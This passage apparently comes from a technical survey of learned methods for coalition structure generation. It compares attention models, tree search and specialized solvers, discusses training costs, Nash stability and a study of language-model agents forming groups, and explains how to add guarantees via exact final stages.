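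Every method had 60 seconds per problem. The new method spent 50 seconds proposing coalitions and 10 choosing among them. The table gives the average score as a share of the optimum. For 200 commuters and 100 students, where the optimum was unknown, it gives the score as a share of the specialized method's result.

| Task | Agents | Attention model | Best tree search | Specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
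| Shared rides | 50 | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Shared rides | 100 | 76% | 88% | 98% |
| Shared rides | 200 | 65% | 2% | 100% |
| Student teams | 50 | 97% | 84% | 99% |
| Student teams | 60 | 95% | 78% | 99% |
| Student teams | 100 | 92% | under 1% | 100% |

The specialized method for each task did best throughout. The tree searches are versions of CSG-UCT, the Monte Carlo method from the previous section. The attention model clearly beat them on student teams, where greedy merging easily produces teams that break the rules. On shared rides, greedy tree search beat the attention model with 50 and 100 commuters. Fenoy and colleagues describe their ridesharing results at those two sizes as comparable to the specialized method's, but they trail it by 9 and 22 percentage points.

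The model's advantage is that the same design works for both tasks, so nobody has to write a new search method for each application. Someone still has to supply the features, the values and the training problems.

### The cost of training and the limits of reuse

Training took 12 to 24 hours on one graphics processor, but a company can train the model once and use it on all later problems. A model that needs 24 hours of training and then one minute per problem saves time overall from the 25th problem, compared with a solver that takes an hour per problem. In the tests by Fenoy and colleagues, however, the specialized methods also took only a minute, so training saved design work but no computing time.

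Training also requires many coalition values. The published settings amount to about 10 million training problems, with at least two values for each. At one second per value, computing 20 million values would take about eight months on one processor. Nine ridesharing problems with 50 commuters have about that many possible groups, and a single problem with 200 commuters has more than 100 times as many. Learning can therefore save a lot of computation when each value is slow to compute and similar problems keep coming up.

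These savings depend on later problems resembling the training problems. Fenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not generalize well to larger problems. On shared rides, its score fell from 89% to 65% as the number of commuters rose from 50 to 200. Some of this fall may come from the time limit rather than the network. A network that proposes 50,000 groups would cover 2% of all possible groups for 50 commuters but only 0.002% for 200.

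Later work has tried to make networks less dependent on the number of agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Agent Grouping in Cooperative Systems* (2025) uses a network that encodes each agent separately and then combines the results, for example by averaging. The order of the agents doesn't matter, and the network accepts any number of them without modification, but it won't necessarily handle larger groups well. An average is the same for two identical agents as for twenty, so a network that uses only the average cannot distinguish a small team from an overcrowded one.

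A change in the values can be harder to notice than a change in size. If a city introduces a congestion charge, fuller cars become more valuable, but a network trained under the old rules will keep proposing the same groups. A final stage that looks up the true value of each proposal can reject groups that are no longer good, but it cannot add good ones that the network leaves out. Retraining would fix this, but it would require a new set of values.

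The choice of test problem matters as much for learned methods as for the others. *QGNN* (2022) tests a neural network on a version of coalition structure generation where each coalition performs a task. The network learns how much each agent's decision contributes to the total reward. A coalition's value is the average of its members' scores for the task, with a penalty if nobody does the task, so n·m scores determine all the values for n agents and m tasks. If the coalition sizes are fixed, finding the best members is a standard assignment problem that software can solve exactly and quickly. When there are few tasks, a program can solve this problem for every combination of sizes. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that the network could handle values with less structure.

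### Agents that learn to negotiate

In all the methods so far, one program decides for everyone. Selfish agents may instead decide for themselves, each trying to increase its own reward rather than V(CS).

An early example is *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020). Five agents had different weights, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to earn a fixed reward. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a way to share the reward. If all the members accepted, the game ended and everyone else received nothing. Otherwise, the game either continued to another round or, with a fixed probability, ended with no reward for anyone.

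The agents trained against one another for 500,000 games, using 150 sets of weights, and then played with 50 new sets. They earned 20.3% of the reward on average. A hand-written program that demanded a share in proportion to its weight earned 17.8% in the same position. A stronger program earned 18.5%. It based its demands on the Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over all the orders in which a team could assemble. (Five agents who share one reward cannot average more than 20%, so the first figure probably doesn't count all positions equally.)

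These results show that agents can learn to bargain, but they don't measure the quality of a coalition structure. Only one team could form, and every successful team earned the same reward, so the total reward depended only on whether the agents agreed.

Selfish agents that train together also lack the guarantee of convergence that a single learner can have. Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, explain that each agent's best policy changes as the others learn, so training may never settle. Bachrach and colleagues warn that their agents may cycle through policies during training.

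### A stable structure may not be the best one

A coalition structure is Nash-stable if no single agent would prefer to leave its coalition to join another in the structure or to be alone. Whether a structure is stable depends on how coalitions share their value. If members share equally, the best structure in the four-agent example, {1}, {2}, {3,4}, is not stable, because agent 4 gets 40 from the pair {3,4} but would get 45 alone.

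None of the 15 structures is stable under equal sharing. Agent 4 gets at most 40 in any coalition with others, so it always prefers to be alone. But whenever agent 4 is alone, agent 1 wants to join it, because agent 1 would get 40, half of the pair's 80, and can get no more than 30 without agent 4. Agents who follow their own interests would keep switching coalitions forever.

Pairwise values avoid this problem if each agent's payoff is the sum of its weights with the other members of its coalition. When an agent moves, its own gain then equals the rise in V(CS). The structure with the highest total is therefore always stable, but so is every local optimum under single-agent moves. Take four agents A, B, C and D with these weights:

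| Pair | AB | CD | AC | BD | AD | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −10 | −10 |

The structure {A,B}, {C,D} is worth 4. If A moved to the other pair, its payoff would fall from 2 to −7, and the same holds for the other agents, so the structure is stable. However, {A,C}, {B,D} is worth 6. If we raise the weights of 3 to 100 and lower those of −10 to −1,000, the first structure remains stable at 4, while the optimum rises to 200. Stability therefore does not guarantee any finite bound β.

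Agents may also have to learn their preferences from old records. In *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, Cohen (2026) studies a consulting firm that cannot experiment with new teams. The firm must use a fixed set of data on past projects to find a division in which no consultant could gain more than a small amount by moving. The data must cover the teams that would result if one consultant moved. For example, if a move would create a finance team of a certain size, the records must include a finance team of that size. Cohen proves that this condition is sufficient, and that no weaker one is, when the records show how well each pair of colleagues worked together. When they show only each consultant's overall satisfaction, the proof needs a stricter condition.

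### Language models that choose their own coalitions

Guo and colleagues studied these choices with six language-model agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each episode began with a question and a starting division into groups. In every round, each agent could request a move, and one agent could move. The episode ended when no agent requested a move or after 30 rounds. They ran 400 episodes for each of six ways of making the choices.

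| How the agents chose | Episodes that ended in a stable structure |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| Direct question | 41.8% |
| Greedy rule | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Structured questions about skills and coordination costs | 73.2% |

The structured questions also made the agents more consistent, with agents giving the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the direct question. With the structured questions, the share of stable outcomes fell from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten.

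Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, rather than calculating their payoffs. By the study's formula, each of the six agents gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 from an equal split in a pair, and even less in a larger group. Every agent should therefore prefer to be alone, so the only stable structure is six singletons. Yet the groups that formed had about two members on average, and even randomly assigned groups counted as stable in 28.3% of episodes. The percentages therefore measure how often the agents said they were content, which may differ from how often they had no better option.

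Six agents have only 63 coalitions and 203 coalition structures, so a program can calculate the value of every structure almost instantly. Even ten agents have only 115,975 structures. The study gives useful evidence about how language models make group decisions, but it doesn't show that they can find good structures when there are too many to check. It also tested models from 2024, and current ones may choose more consistently.

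### Restoring some guarantees

A trained model comes without a bound β, but a program can add checks, the simplest of which ensures feasibility. As the model builds a structure, the program can set the probability of choosing an agent already in a coalition to zero and leave any remaining agents as singletons. The result is then always a valid coalition structure, though possibly a poor one.

The program can also run a classical method and keep the better of the two structures. If the classical method guarantees β = 2, the better structure has the same guarantee. The comparison has to use true values, because predicted values could make the worse structure look better. This takes at most 2n queries. For 1,000 agents and arbitrary values, the classical method may be greedy merging, which has no finite bound and so adds no guarantee.

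An exact final stage can recombine coalitions from the model's structure and the classical method's structure into one worth more than either. In the four-agent example, suppose the model returns {1,2}, {3,4}, worth 130, and the classical method returns the four singletons, worth 140. Keeping the better structure gives 140, but an exact solver that can use any coalition from either structure finds {1}, {2}, {3,4}, worth 150.

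The final stage is exact only for the coalitions it receives. If the model proposes only {1,2,4}, {2,3,4} and the singletons, the best result is 145. The linear relaxation can prove this with prices of 30, 40, 25 and 50 for the four agents, since no proposed coalition is worth more than the total price of its members. But {3,4} is worth 80 and its members' prices add up to only 75, so 145 is not a limit for all structures. To get a valid β from such prices, a solver must also search the coalitions the model didn't propose, as in column generation.
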